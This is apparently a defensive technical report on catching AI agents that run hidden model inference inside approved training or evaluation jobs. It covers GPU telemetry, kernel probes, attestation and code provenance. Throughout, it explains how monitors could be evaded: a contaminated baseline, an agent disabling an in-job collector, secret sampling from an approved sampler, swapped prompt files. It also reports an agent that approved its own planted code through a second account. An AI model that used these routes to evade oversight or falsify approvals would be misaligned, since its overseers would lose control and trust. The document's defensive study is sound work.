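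Some NVIDIA GPUs can be divided into as many as seven partitions, and DCGM can report on each one. If two processes share a GPU that hasn't been partitioned, readings for the whole chip combine their work. NVIDIA notes that a tensor activity of 20% could mean that all the processors were fully busy for a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of them were fully busy the whole time. Other counters can help distinguish these cases, but they still don't show which process was responsible.

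Engineers can also change the pattern for good reasons. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta reduced power swings on a cluster of 83,000 GPUs, because such swings can damage equipment or disturb the electricity grid. Meta runs meaningless calculations on the tensor cores whenever the training job leaves them free. These calculations can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slow training by less than 3%. They completely removed the training pulses from the cluster's power readings. They probably also raise tensor activity during quiet periods, when a monitor would look for memory-limited generation.

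Meta's control system also lowers GPU power limits when part of a building nears its electrical capacity, so a job's power draw can change even when its code stays the same. Researchers often change the code too, and a larger batch, a different number format, longer texts or an extra evaluation can each shift the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic. A classifier trained on last month's jobs might flag these changes, or its training data might have been so varied that it accepts almost anything.

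### Comparing a job with its own baseline

A monitor can compare a job with recordings of the same declared work instead of with every other job. Kimpson tested this on one H200 with a current probe and a small model of 168 million weights. The declared work was prompt processing, generation and idling. A program learned the patterns in five-second recordings of this work, without any examples of model training, and flagged recordings that looked different.

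The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained hidden training, including training disguised in ways new to it. In a continuous test, it raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive recordings. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of generation, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm result is less impressive than it sounds.

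A company could record an approved training job in the same way and look for anything that doesn't resemble it. The method doesn't depend on the kind of work declared, so it could in principle detect generation inside training. Nobody has yet shown how well it would work on a large job, and Kimpson's results show several ways a baseline can fail.

The first problem is that the baseline recordings can be incomplete. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the baseline, the monitor flagged all of it. Such gaps are inconvenient but easy to notice. A company would see a similar burst of alarms whenever a researcher added an evaluation missing from the baseline, and would have to make new recordings.

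A contaminated baseline is more dangerous because it may cause no alarms. Kimpson added 18 recordings of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all of the hidden training in the most difficult test, where training and generation ran simultaneously without pauses, but it still flagged training that ran alone. If an agent's script secretly samples from a model from its first step, a baseline made from that script will include the sampling as normal activity. The company therefore needs to record the baseline from a version of the job whose code it trusts, as it would when rerunning a segment.

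Baselines also change from day to day. One based on about four minutes of generation flagged 29% of the generation recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own run. Kimpson recommends recording baselines over several sessions. He also recommends regularly testing the monitor with work that should cause an alarm and that resembles the declared work as closely as the hidden work might. For a pretraining job, the security team could run a short, authorised burst of generation and check that the monitor flags it.

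Comparing a job with even a good baseline can only show that it behaved differently from the recorded runs. Kimpson's monitor also flagged non-AI programs and training runs that discarded every weight update, and its scores did not distinguish these from real training. In a reinforcement-learning job, the baseline includes the approved rollouts, so extra answers from the same sampler would match it. The monitor might flag the job if generation took up much more of each step than before, but the owner could have a good explanation, such as longer answers. To check that explanation, an investigator would need the sampler's request logs or the generated text.

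## Monitoring processes, GPU operations, files and connections on the node

GPU counters can show that a chip is generating text, but not which program is responsible, which weights it loaded or where its output went. The node's operating system starts processes, opens files and sets up ordinary network connections, so a monitor there can record all three. But once a program has set up a GPU, it can send work to the chip without going through the operating system, so recording that work takes a different tool.

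### Small programs in the kernel

Programs request services from the kernel, the core of the operating system, through system calls, such as those that open a file or start another program. eBPF lets an administrator attach small programs to events inside the Linux kernel, including system calls. *eBeeMetrics* (2026) explains that such a program runs each time its event occurs, without changes to the application being observed. Before loading the program, the kernel checks that it will finish and will access only memory it is allowed to use. Loading it also requires privileges that an ordinary job lacks.

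*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, rates kernel-level monitoring as the hardest kind to bypass, because a process would have to break into the kernel or run outside the monitored environment. But system calls only show what a process did, such as opening a file, and not whether doing so served its task. The specification therefore treats kernel monitoring as a backstop for monitors that have information about the agent's task.

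### Processes and the files they open

A process tree records which process started which. In the tax-law job, the batch script starts Python, which starts one training process per GPU and a few helpers that load data. If any of these processes starts a separate model server, the server appears as a new branch, with its program name and arguments.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used eBPF to build a tree of an agent's process and its descendants, and filtered events in the kernel so that only those from processes in the tree reached the monitor. Such a tree doesn't show the connection when one process writes a file and an unrelated process later reads it. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks these connections with markers. A marked process passes its marker to any process it starts and any file it writes, and an unmarked process that reads a marked file becomes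 marked. In one test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an independent program then read it. An application-level log missed the connection, but each of Agent-Warden's two versions recovered it in all 30 runs on each of two machines.

A company would like to follow a script in this way from the agent that wrote it to the job that runs it. Agent-Warden can't yet do that across a cluster, because it keeps the file markers in one machine's memory, and they disappear if the machine restarts or reclaims that memory.

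File records are most useful for tracking weights. When a process opens a checkpoint, the record gives the file's path, the process and the time, and the tax-law job needs to open only one model. However, programs often map a weight file into memory instead of requesting its contents through read calls, as the inference program llama.cpp can. A monitor that counts bytes in read calls would undercount the weights loaded this way. Cui and colleagues say their tool does not yet cover memory-mapped files. The monitor should therefore record both file openings and mappings. Neither record will show whether the job is putting weights it already loaded for approved work to a new use.

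### Network connections

The kernel can record where an ordinary connection goes and how much data is sent, but the contents are usually encrypted. AgentSight captures the contents by attaching probes to the encryption library's read and write functions, where the text is readable. In one test, an agent followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a password file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model identified an attack from the merged record.

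These probes could reveal the code that an agent asked a model service to write for a private deployment. If the deployed model then ran inside the job, the probes wouldn't capture its output, because that text wouldn't have to pass through an encrypted connection.

GPU clusters also use a faster kind of transfer, RDMA, in which network cards copy data directly between the memories of different machines. *GPU-Initiated Communication* (2026) describes how a program queues a transfer and notifies the card by writing to one of its registers, without a system call for each transfer. With suitable driver settings, the GPU can send the notification itself. Kernel-level monitoring can therefore record the setup but not the individual transfers. *SigmaTrace* (2026) records them by putting ordinary memory in place of the card's register to intercept each notification.

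### The sequence of GPU operations

A model's calculations reach the GPU as a long series of operations, such as multiplying two matrices. Engineers also call these operations kernels, but they are unrelated to the operating-system kernel.

Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, explain that system-call records miss GPU operations because part of NVIDIA's driver runs inside the job's own process. This part writes commands to a buffer, then notifies the GPU by writing to a register that the process can reach directly. Only tasks that need special privileges, such as mapping memory, go through the kernel. A system-call log can therefore show that a process prepared a GPU for work, but not the operations that followed. Yan and colleagues captured the commands by modifying the kernel part of the driver to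 pause the program at each notification and copy the buffer.

The kernel driver can help control which processes use a GPU. *gpu_ext* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds points to NVIDIA's driver where an eBPF program can accept or reject a new hardware queue for GPU work. A company could use something similar to list the processes that set up queues on each GPU and block unexpected ones. A process that already had permission could still run extra work.

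Tools that record individual GPU operations commonly use CUPTI, NVIDIA's library for building profilers. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that uses CUPTI to record every operation's name, start time, duration and stream (the queue it ran in). The system ran for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs, each of which performed between 10,000 and 100,000 operations a minute.

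*ProfInfer* (Zou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches eBPF probes to functions in llama.cpp. One of these functions runs once to process a prompt and once for each generation step, and its probe records the batch size each time. The table compares the measured overhead.

| Source | What the tool records | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Links between processes and files | 0.2–3.5% longer running time |
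| Zheng and colleagues, AgentSight | Processes, files, connections and model traffic | 0.4–4.9% on three coding tasks, 2.9% on average |
| Zou and colleagues, ProfInfer | Steps and operations in one inference program | 1.7–4% slower generation, or 0.1% without individual operations |
| Zhou and colleagues | All GPU operations, training phases and Python activity | Under 2% longer training steps |
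| Zhou and colleagues, testing PyTorch Profiler | A detailed trace of the training program | 20–44% longer steps, then a crash when memory ran out |

Profiling overhead rises steeply with the level of detail. *Argus* (2026), an unrelated measurement tool, reports that NVIDIA's Nsight Systems added 1.19 microseconds to each GPU operation, while CUPTI's instruction-level profiling added 3.85–12.92 milliseconds. On a GPU running 100,000 operations a minute, Nsight Systems would add about 0.1 seconds to each minute of work, and CUPTI's instruction-level profiling would add more than six minutes. Running a profiler continuously can also cause failures. In Tencent's tests, Nsight Systems caused one training run to produce invalid numbers and another to hang.

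Detailed profiling provides better evidence. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method that used 24 counters for each operation to distinguish families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy. A company could reserve this profiling for short tests of suspicious jobs.

For continuous monitoring, the order and number of operations may be enough. Zhou and colleagues found that GPUs with the same role in a training job repeat identical sequences of operations. ARGUS uses this regularity to find slow GPUs. It could also help find unapproved work, though nobody has tested it for this purpose. If one of 64 GPUs ran generation operations while its peers ran none, the difference should be obvious. ARGUS compresses each GPU's record from about 10 megabytes to 2.7 kilobytes per training step, but the difference would still be visible because the compressed record keeps a count for every type of operation. If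 every GPU did the same hidden work, comparing them with one another would not reveal it, and the company would need a recording of a trusted run for comparison.

Reinforcement-learning jobs normally generate tokens, so the number of tokens matters more than the type of operation. Each generation step adds one token to every answer in the batch, so multiplying the number of steps by the batch size gives a token count to compare with the job's reported rollouts. ProfInfer's probes collect the step count and batch size, but the tests used small computers and small models. The probes also need an inference program whose functions engineers have already identified.

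### One request through the records

Suppose an approved evaluation of the 70-billion-weight tax-law model is running on eight GPUs. The evaluation code starts a second process, which loads another copy of the model and answers one private question. The table traces that request.

| Step | What the node can record | What an approved evaluation would show |
|---|---|---|
| The process starts | Program, arguments and parent process | The same kind of start, from the declared evaluation script |
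| It reads the weights | An opening or mapping of the checkpoint files, about 140 gigabytes | The same files, usually opened when the evaluation begins |
| It reserves GPU memory | Driver calls and the extra memory in use | One reservation for each declared copy of the model |
| It receives the question | A file read or a connection, or nothing if the question is already in memory | A read from the approved question set |
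| It processes the question and writes an answer | One pass over the prompt, then a similar sequence of operations for each token | The same operations |
| It saves or sends the answer | A file write or a connection, or nothing if the answer stays in memory | A write to the approved results folder |

An approved evaluation would show all of these steps too. A 500-token answer, whatever its subject, would repeat the GPU operations for the model's 80 layers about 500 times. A monitor therefore has to look for unexpected items or counts, such as an unlisted process, a question file outside the approved set or a second reading of the weights.

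If the code sends the private question to the evaluation's existing sampler, the first three steps leave no new records. The script can also keep both the question and the answer in memory. The monitor would then record only extra generation steps or slightly larger batches, which it could compare with the evaluation's token limit.

### AEGIS and its behaviour limits

AEGIS, the system in *Attestation is All You Need*, connects this kind of monitoring to the scheduler. Li, Niu and colleagues at Texas Tech University and NVIDIA designed it to guard against hijacked agents, which have valid credentials but follow an attacker's instructions. They worry most about an agent that leaks data through its encrypted connection to a model service, because the cluster already permits that traffic.

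Each agent receives a profile of allowed behaviour, which can limit the files and network addresses the agent uses, the tools it runs, its running time and memory, and the data it shares with other agents. A person can write the profile or start from a template, or a language model can draft it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the Slurm job ID so that nobody can substitute a more permissive one.

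On each node, eBPF probes record six system calls, which cover opening, reading and writing files, making connections, sending data and starting programs. Every second, the node sends a signed summary to a central verifier. The verifier also issues random challenges to prevent a node from delaying its reports. It compares the summary with the profile and looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another reads soon afterwards. The response depends on how serious the violation is:

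- For a minor violation, AEGIS slows the job by limiting its processor time and memory.
- For a moderate one, it removes the job's access to shared files.
- For a severe one, it suspends the job.
- For a critical one, it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

The tests covered four attacks. In the first three, an attacker planted instructions in a shared data file, in a temporary folder on a node that several users share, or in the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, one hijacked agent left data for another to send out.

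On a single 256-core node, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds, largely because the researchers launched each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With ten-second intervals, the delay rose to five seconds. The agents sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, but a real attacker might send much more in half a second. These delays don't include the time needed to stop a job.

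The researchers then replayed the attacks against simpler defences. A filter for outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each detected two of the four attacks. A system that analysed each agent's behaviour separately detected none. AEGIS detected all four, but only with an optional list of known attack patterns, or signatures, switched on. Without the list, its other checks detected three and missed the compromised tool. A version that checked only file paths detected none. With only four attacks, each one changes the detection rate by 25 percentage points.

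The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time at the default interval. In worst-case tests that repeated a single system call continuously, the probes made reading files take 28.3% longer and opening them 24.0% longer. In more realistic simulated workloads, overhead was below 5% in 14 of 16 set-ups. It was 0.33% for jobs that mostly computed, which is encouraging for training jobs, and 3.87% for jobs that mostly read and wrote files.

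AEGIS raised no false alarms during six legitimate workflows, one of them a machine-learning pipeline, but these contained only 42 actions in total. Even if those actions had been a random sample of normal work, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action, which would be unworkable on a busy cluster.

The results show that node probes and a central verifier can quickly detect an agent using a forbidden file or address. The results provide no direct evidence about hidden GPU inference, because none of the attacks ran a model and none of the six probes records GPU operations. AEGIS could detect some of the preparation for hidden inference, such as opening a checkpoint outside the profile or starting an unapproved program. It would not flag the tax-law job for sending extra questions to its own sampler and keeping the answers in memory.

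### Where the collector runs

A collector that runs inside the job has the same weakness as the job's own token count, because the agent that writes the code may be able to stop it or falsify its records. *ClawLess* (2026) assumes that an agent can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and will eventually become malicious. The second assumption is a cautious basis for design rather than a finding about real agents. But even a well-meaning agent could disable a collector by mistake, so there is good reason to keep the main records out of the job's reach.

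| Place | What a collector can see there | What the company must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The job's container or process | GPU operations by name, training phases, token counts and possibly the text | The job's code and the collector beside it |
| The node's operating system | Processes, system calls, files, ordinary connections and GPU setup | The kernel, the collector and anyone with administrator rights |
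| A network card that reads the node's memory | Processes, open and mapped files, libraries and TCP connections | The card, its software and the data structures it reads from the kernel |
| Network switches or power probes | Traffic between machines, or changes in power over time | The measuring equipment and the people who manage it |

The most detailed records are collected inside the training process, where they are least protected from tampering. ARGUS loads its CUPTI collector there, which works well for finding slow GPUs because the people running the job have no reason to interfere. If the script is untrusted, the company would need to start the collector itself and check that it covered every process using a GPU. ARGUS also reads the process's memory from outside to see which Python functions are running, which could help connect a burst of generation to the part of the script that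 caused it.

A collector in the node's operating system is safer because, like DCGM, it is normally out of the job's reach. AEGIS and Agent-Warden assume that the kernel is trustworthy, so neither would be reliable after an attacker took over the node. Sending records to another machine immediately would still protect those sent before the takeover. *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (2025) proposes a similar design for diagnosing faults, with a collector on every node and a central system that compares their records, but tested it on only one node.

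Monitoring from separate hardware can reduce dependence on the node. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes software on a BlueField network card, which has its own processor and operating system. The card reads the node's memory directly and reconstructs lists of processes, threads, files and connections. It can raise an alarm when a process is hidden or a program doesn't match the original container image.

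NVIDIA says attackers cannot see this monitor even after compromising the node, but the guide gives no detection tests. The card scans at intervals and could miss something that starts and ends between scans. It needs an accurate map of the kernel's memory, which administrators must renew after each kernel update. It reads only kernel data structures, so it doesn't record GPU operations or generated text. An approved copy of Python running a new script might pass the program check, although the card can flag unexpected command-line arguments.

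NVIDIA says its newer BlueField-4 hardware can enforce rules on network and file access as well, at up to 800 gigabits per second. Enforcement outside the node could stop a job from fetching an unapproved checkpoint, but not from reusing one already in GPU memory.

A power probe like the one Kimpson attached to a GPU doesn't depend on the node's software, but it can't identify the process, file or user behind a change in power. A company can check a detailed source against a protected but less detailed one. For example, if the CUPTI record contains long gaps while the node's own GPU counters show heavy activity, the job has done work that the collector missed.

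## Linking running code and weight access to an approval

Node records can show that a job started an evaluation program and opened the 70-billion-weight model, but not whether a reviewer saw that version of the program or whether the job was supposed to have those weights. Code provenance addresses the first question with verifiable records that connect a running program to its source code, its build and the people who approved it. A company can also require those records before a job can load the weights.

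### From reviewed source to running job

Suppose the tax-law project has its own program for evaluating the model. Linking one run of that program to an approval requires several kinds of evidence, each proving something different.

| Link | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed source | Named people approved this exact version of the code | Whether they understood it |
| Controlled build | A known process made the package from that source | Whether the source is harmless |
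| Signed image | Nobody has changed the package since the build system signed it | Whether this job should be using it |
| Launch check | The package met the company's policy when the job started | What the program loads afterwards |
| Evidence of what ran | The processes and files on the node match the approval | What the work was for |

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification that grades how well an organisation protects its software. Its *Source* part sets four levels for source code. Level 1 requires only a version control system, which keeps every version of each file. Level 2 adds a permanent history with tamper-resistant records of who made each change. At level 3, the system enforces the organisation's own rules, such as tests that must pass. At level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch. Their approval covers the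 final version, so an edit made during the review needs review too. Approval also doesn't carry over to other repositories, so a copy of the tax-law script in another project's repository would need a new approval.

A build turns source code into the package that a machine will run. SLSA's *Build* describes level 1 as a record of the build that is "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record, so a verifier can detect changes made after the build. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys away from the build's own instructions. Protecting the keys matters if an agent wrote those instructions, because the instructions could otherwise use the keys to sign a false record.

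Signing each part of a piece of software doesn't protect the whole. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes how attackers who broke into the Linux Mint website redirected downloads to a modified disk image, although every package in the image was signed. In the paper's framework, the project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps for producing the software, their order and who may perform each one. Every person or machine that performs a step signs a record of its input and output files, and a verifier checks that the files leaving one step are the same files that entered the next. The owner can also require several parties to perform a step and agree on the result, for example by building the evaluation program twice on separate machines.

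Torres-Arias and colleagues compared three deployments of in-toto with 30 past attacks and concluded that the deployments could have addressed between 83% and 100% of the attacks. According to in-toto's *Getting started*, the verifier also checks that the layout hasn't expired, so a company could let an old approval lapse. But the chain of signed steps ends at the finished product, before anyone runs it.

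Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check that extends the chain to the launch. Borg runs Google's jobs, each under a service identity that the job uses to get data from other services. When someone submits a job, Borg's controller uses Binary Authorization to check whether the job meets the policy for that identity. The controller gives the job the certificate that proves its identity only if it passes. An employee who has permission to launch jobs still can't launch a package that fails the check.

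By default, the policy requires the package to be traceable to readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months. The code and the job's settings, including command-line flags, must come from the shared repository, which generally means someone has reviewed them. In an emergency, staff can override the check by giving a reason, and the override alerts the central security team. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) report in *How Google Does It* that Borg launches more than four billion containers a week, so a large number of launches does not prevent this kind of check.

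After launch, a separate process checks at least once a day that jobs still conform to their policies. The 12.5-hour tax-law job could start and finish between two checks. The checks also do not track what the program computes, so evidence for the last link has to come from the node's own process and file records.

### One signed program, two prompt files

Suppose the evaluation program passes every check in the table. It reads 2,000 tax questions from a file, sends each one to the model and saves the answers. An agent then runs the same program with a file of private questions. The source review, build record and signature all remain valid, because the program hasn't changed.

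The launch check might detect the different file, because a new file path on the command line would need review under Google's default policy. If only the file's contents changed, the flags would still match the approved ones.

The company can close this gap by recording a hash of the prompt file in the approval. The evaluation program, which a reviewer has already read, would then reject any file with a different hash. Somebody still has to check the questions before approving the hash. At 200 tokens each, 2,000 questions come to roughly 300,000 words, which would take a person about 20 hours to read. A second model could screen them much faster, but either the person or the model might miss a few private questions that resembled the rest.

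Hashes work only for inputs that exist before the job starts. Some evaluations use a simulated customer whose second question depends on the model's first answer. The approval could cover the program that plays the customer, but checking that the conversation stayed on tax would require a monitor that reads it.

OWASP's conference presentation *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* lists "malicious but properly-built source code" among the problems that SLSA does not solve on its own. The prompt-file case is harder still, because the source code isn't malicious and the program sends questions to a model, as it was written to do.

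### Why the chain is weaker in machine learning

Google acknowledges that human review before deployment doesn't suit a few kinds of work, "notably iterative development of machine learning code". It uses other controls for this work but doesn't describe them. Several common practices in machine learning make the chain hard to apply.

Most training code is written in Python. The build system signs a compiled program before it reaches the machine, but Python reads source code while the job runs. The signed image may therefore contain Python and its libraries but not the training script, train.py, which sits on shared storage. Putting the script inside the image, or having the launcher check its hash, would fix this, but every edit would then need a new record, and a researcher may make dozens of edits in a day.

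Settings files have the same problem, since changing one line can select a different Python function to score the answers. If a reviewer approves the script without its settings, the approval doesn't specify which job may run.

A notebook lets a researcher type code into a live session and run the pieces in any order. The launch check approves the notebook program before the researcher has written any of the code it will run. A company can record each piece as it runs so that an investigator can review it later, but recording doesn't stop the code from running.

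Many jobs also download packages when they start, and receive whatever version the package server offers at that moment. Listing the exact version and hash of every package fixes this, and so does an internal store of approved packages. Both show that the job received the expected package, but not that anyone has read its code. Google says it often lacks the same review controls for changes that outside developers make to open-source software.

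Some code doesn't exist until the job is running. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can translate a model's Python code into GPU programs suited to the particular chip and batch size, and no build system can sign those programs in advance. The company can instead vouch for the compiler and the code that goes into it. It should also protect any folder where jobs store compiled programs for reuse, because a job that loads a program from that folder is running code from an earlier job.

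Finally, some approved programs are so general that approving them barely limits what a job can do. A Python interpreter runs any script, and an inference server responds to any prompt. For these programs, a useful approval has to specify the whole combination of image, script, settings, model and input files.

### Review when AI writes most of the code

The first link depends on someone reading the code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* (2026). The typical engineer there merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. If one other person must read every change, each engineer also has about eight times as much code to review.

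Under SLSA's rule for two-party review, the number of people who must review a change depends on whose identity is used to submit it. The rule requires two trusted persons, defined as humans whom the organisation has authorised. An agent doesn't count as one, so two people must review any code it submits under its own identity. If the agent uses a researcher's account, the records list the researcher as the author, and only one other person has to review the code, even though the researcher may not have read it.

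Organisations can exempt a "trusted robot" from review, but only if no one acting alone can influence its identity or code. This definition suits a program that copies files between repositories, but an agent that takes instructions from whoever is using it would be hard to fit into it.

According to Anthropic's April report, people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, which contain some of its research code and the large majority of the nontrivial code it uses directly in model development or infrastructure. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for common errors, obvious security flaws and differences between a change's stated purpose and its effects.

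The comparison of purpose and effect is the most relevant to hidden inference. If an agent described a change as "record the validation loss" and the code also started a sampler, the reviewer should notice the mismatch. But Anthropic says this review matters mainly for infrastructure, because researchers merge their code into the main codebase less consistently. The tax-law training script is research code and might never reach either reviewer. Where possible, Anthropic also runs automatic tests of its security rules, such as checking that two nodes can't communicate if they aren't supposed to. Such tests help limit what an unreviewed script can reach once it is running.

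Anthropic's report gives no detection rates for these reviews. The nearest evidence comes from its monitors, which read transcripts of agents' actions. Anthropic tested them on benchmarks in which an agent pursues a hidden side task alongside its main one. On SHADE-Arena, the monitors flagged the great majority of attempts. They did worse on a harder set and missed most attempts in its hardest version, although Anthropic considers that version less like its own set-up. These results suggest that an AI reviewer can find many planted tasks, but a transcript contains much more evidence of an agent's intentions than a finished script does.

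A flag is useful only if someone acts on it. Anthropic filters flags before people see them. It added five transcripts to a day's traffic from a red-team exercise in which testers had tried to get past the monitor, and the filter let four of them through to people. The same filter dropped flags on two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of cluster jobs.

People make similar mistakes. In August, Anthropic reported that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about reinforcement-learning environments (the practice tasks and scoring code that such jobs load), so flawed environments stayed in training longer. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and in April it paused all changes to them for about a month. During the pause, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix.

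The second reviewer also has to be independent of the first. rud.is describes a security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent added hidden malicious code to a genuine bug fix for an open-source project. The agent then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. A rule that only counts accounts would have accepted this, so a company has to confirm that the accounts belong to different people. The concern is milder when the reviewer is a model from the same family as the author, but both may miss the same problems.

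### Releasing weights only to approved software

Provenance has more force if a job cannot load the weights without it. The company could store each checkpoint in encrypted form and keep the key in a separate service. Attestation, which is signed evidence of what software a machine is running, would then decide who gets the key:

1. The job asks the key service for access to a named checkpoint.
2. The service replies with a random number, which prevents the node from reusing old evidence.
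3. Security hardware on the node signs that number together with a hash of the software the node has loaded.
4. The service compares the hash with the approved package and confirms that a second employee has approved this job's access.
5. The service releases the key to that job, which decrypts the weights into memory.

Google's system already does something similar for data. A job receives its certificate only after passing the launch check, and dataset owners can require jobs to meet particular requirements before they can read the data. A company could restrict access to its checkpoints in the same way.

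This gate would stop an agent from fetching a second copy of the model for an inference program it wrote itself, because the program's hash would not be on the list. An approved program could still answer private questions. The gate also has little effect once the weights are in memory. Anthropic requires privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, which limits the use of stolen credentials, but a job that loaded its weights at the start could keep using them for all 12.5 hours.

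Anthropic's current controls deal with a different threat. Its list of pre-approved software applies to employees' devices, so it doesn't determine what runs on a GPU node. Its weight-security programme is aimed at outside criminals and unsophisticated insiders. The programme excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An agent that writes approved fine-tuning jobs has much the same access. In August, Anthropic reported that it had since reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to such systems, which leaves fewer places where a hidden job could start.

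### Confidential computing on GPUs

With ordinary attestation, anyone who takes over the node's operating system can still read the decrypted weights. Confidential computing protects against this by running the job in an environment whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even an administrator cannot read it. NVIDIA's H100 and later datacenter GPUs can join such an environment. The GPU signs a report on its identity and firmware, and the system encrypts data passing between the main processor and the GPU. The key service could require valid reports from both the processor and the GPU before releasing a key.

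In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured how much confidential computing slows language model inference. Calculations inside the GPU ran at almost full speed, and most of the delay came from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. The overhead was below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. These figures may not apply to training across many nodes, because it moves far more data between machines.

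A bigger difficulty is that confidential computing was designed for customers who don't trust the machine's owner, whereas here the company owns the machine and wants to monitor the job. In full confidential mode, the H100 switches off its performance counters to avoid leaking information, so the company would lose the tensor and memory readings that help distinguish training from generation. Monitoring from the node's operating system would also miss processes inside the sealed environment. The company would have to include its own collector in the approved image and have the key service refuse any image without one.

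For hidden inference, confidential computing mainly makes the key service's decision more reliable. It can prove that the approved evaluation program is running on a genuine GPU and that nobody on the node can copy the weights, but the proof would be the same with either prompt file. Someone with physical access to the hardware may be able to defeat the protection altogether, but a job's code doesn't have that access.

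### Counting samples at a central service

Evaluation jobs don't need access to the weights if a central service does their sampling, as Thinking Machines' Tinker does for its users. Any attempt by such a job to open a checkpoint would be suspicious in itself.

Each job would receive a credential that names the job, the permitted model and the token budget from the job's purpose statement. The service would count every token it generated for that credential and stop at the limit. The tax-law project's reinforcement-learning stage had a budget of 250 million tokens and an expected use of about 205 million. If the service generated 230 million but the training program received only 205 million, the owner would need to account for the other 25 million.

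The service can also keep the text. Anthropic said in April that it logs all of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes and most evaluation episodes, which allows later investigation unless someone tampers with the logs. Storing text takes far fewer resources than reading it. rud.is reports that one of Anthropic's monitors read only 0.02% of the internal traffic outside the main agent categories, and not consistently. At that rate, a monitor would read about 41 of the 204,800 answers in the tax-law job. If 1,000 of the answers were private, it would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one. A 95% chance would require reading about 600 answers, or 0.3% of the total, which is feasible for a single high-risk job.

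Turning off a control should not also turn off its log. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for traffic from outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, according to rud.is, and nobody noticed for eleven months. A sampling service that lets a job turn off its token limit should therefore still count the job's tokens.

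Credentials can leak too. In April, contractors used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, and for about two weeks that key could be used to access Mythos Preview. They did not access the weights. A job's credential should therefore work only from the nodes allocated to that job and only until the job ends.

Central sampling is harder to use for reinforcement learning. The model changes at every step, so the trainer must keep sending new weights to the service, and the delay could leave GPUs idle. The trainer also keeps a copy of the weights, which it could sample from locally without going through the service. To prevent that, the company would have to move the weight updates into the service too, as Tinker does.

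### Whether the gates would slow research too much

Like detailed purpose statements, these gates would delay exploratory research. OWASP's presentation says the overhead is tolerable in container pipelines, but in tight development loops "every second becomes political". Google exempts iterative machine-learning code from its usual review.

Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how much a large security effort disrupts other work. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic says most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. The effort covered far more than access to weights, so building one gate would be less disruptive. Anthropic's experience also doesn't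 measure the small delays that would remain once the gate was built, which are researchers' main objection.

As with purpose statements, the company could reserve the full set of checks for jobs that load the most capable weights. Google similarly allows development jobs to run with fewer controls if they can't access sensitive data. Suppose the tax-law team makes 200 runs, 190 of them to find bugs using a small model and ten using the 70-billion-weight model. If the full checks take an hour of someone's time per run, checking every run takes 200 hours and checking only the large-model runs takes ten.

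This saves little time for people who study how the most capable models fail, but exempting them would remove the checks from some of the jobs where a hidden deployment could do the most harm. A fixed workspace would be a better compromise. The researcher could change scripts without getting each one approved, but the scripts would run under tighter limits, in an approved image with no outside connections and with a daily token limit. The workspace would also keep a complete log for someone to review afterwards.

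The storage system should also automatically apply a model's access restriction to any checkpoint fine-tuned from it, because the checkpoint is about as capable as the original. Otherwise one approved training run would produce a copy that any later job could load.

These rules are easier to impose on a new model than on one already in wide use. Lees and Chuvakin recall that Google first ran its launch policies in a mode that only reported violations, and its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically uses that mode only briefly, to confirm that the rules are correct, and then starts blocking violations. A developer could do the same with its next model by encrypting the first checkpoint and issuing keys only to approved jobs, before hundreds of scripts depend on reading the files directly.

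## Combining signals, handling false alarms and stopping a job

Compute accounting, GPU counters, node records and provenance checks can each flag a suspicious job. But if hidden inference is rare, almost every job they flag will be legitimate, even when the detectors are very accurate. A company needs an affordable way to sort these alarms, and a way to stop a job quickly when an alarm turns out to be real.

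### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

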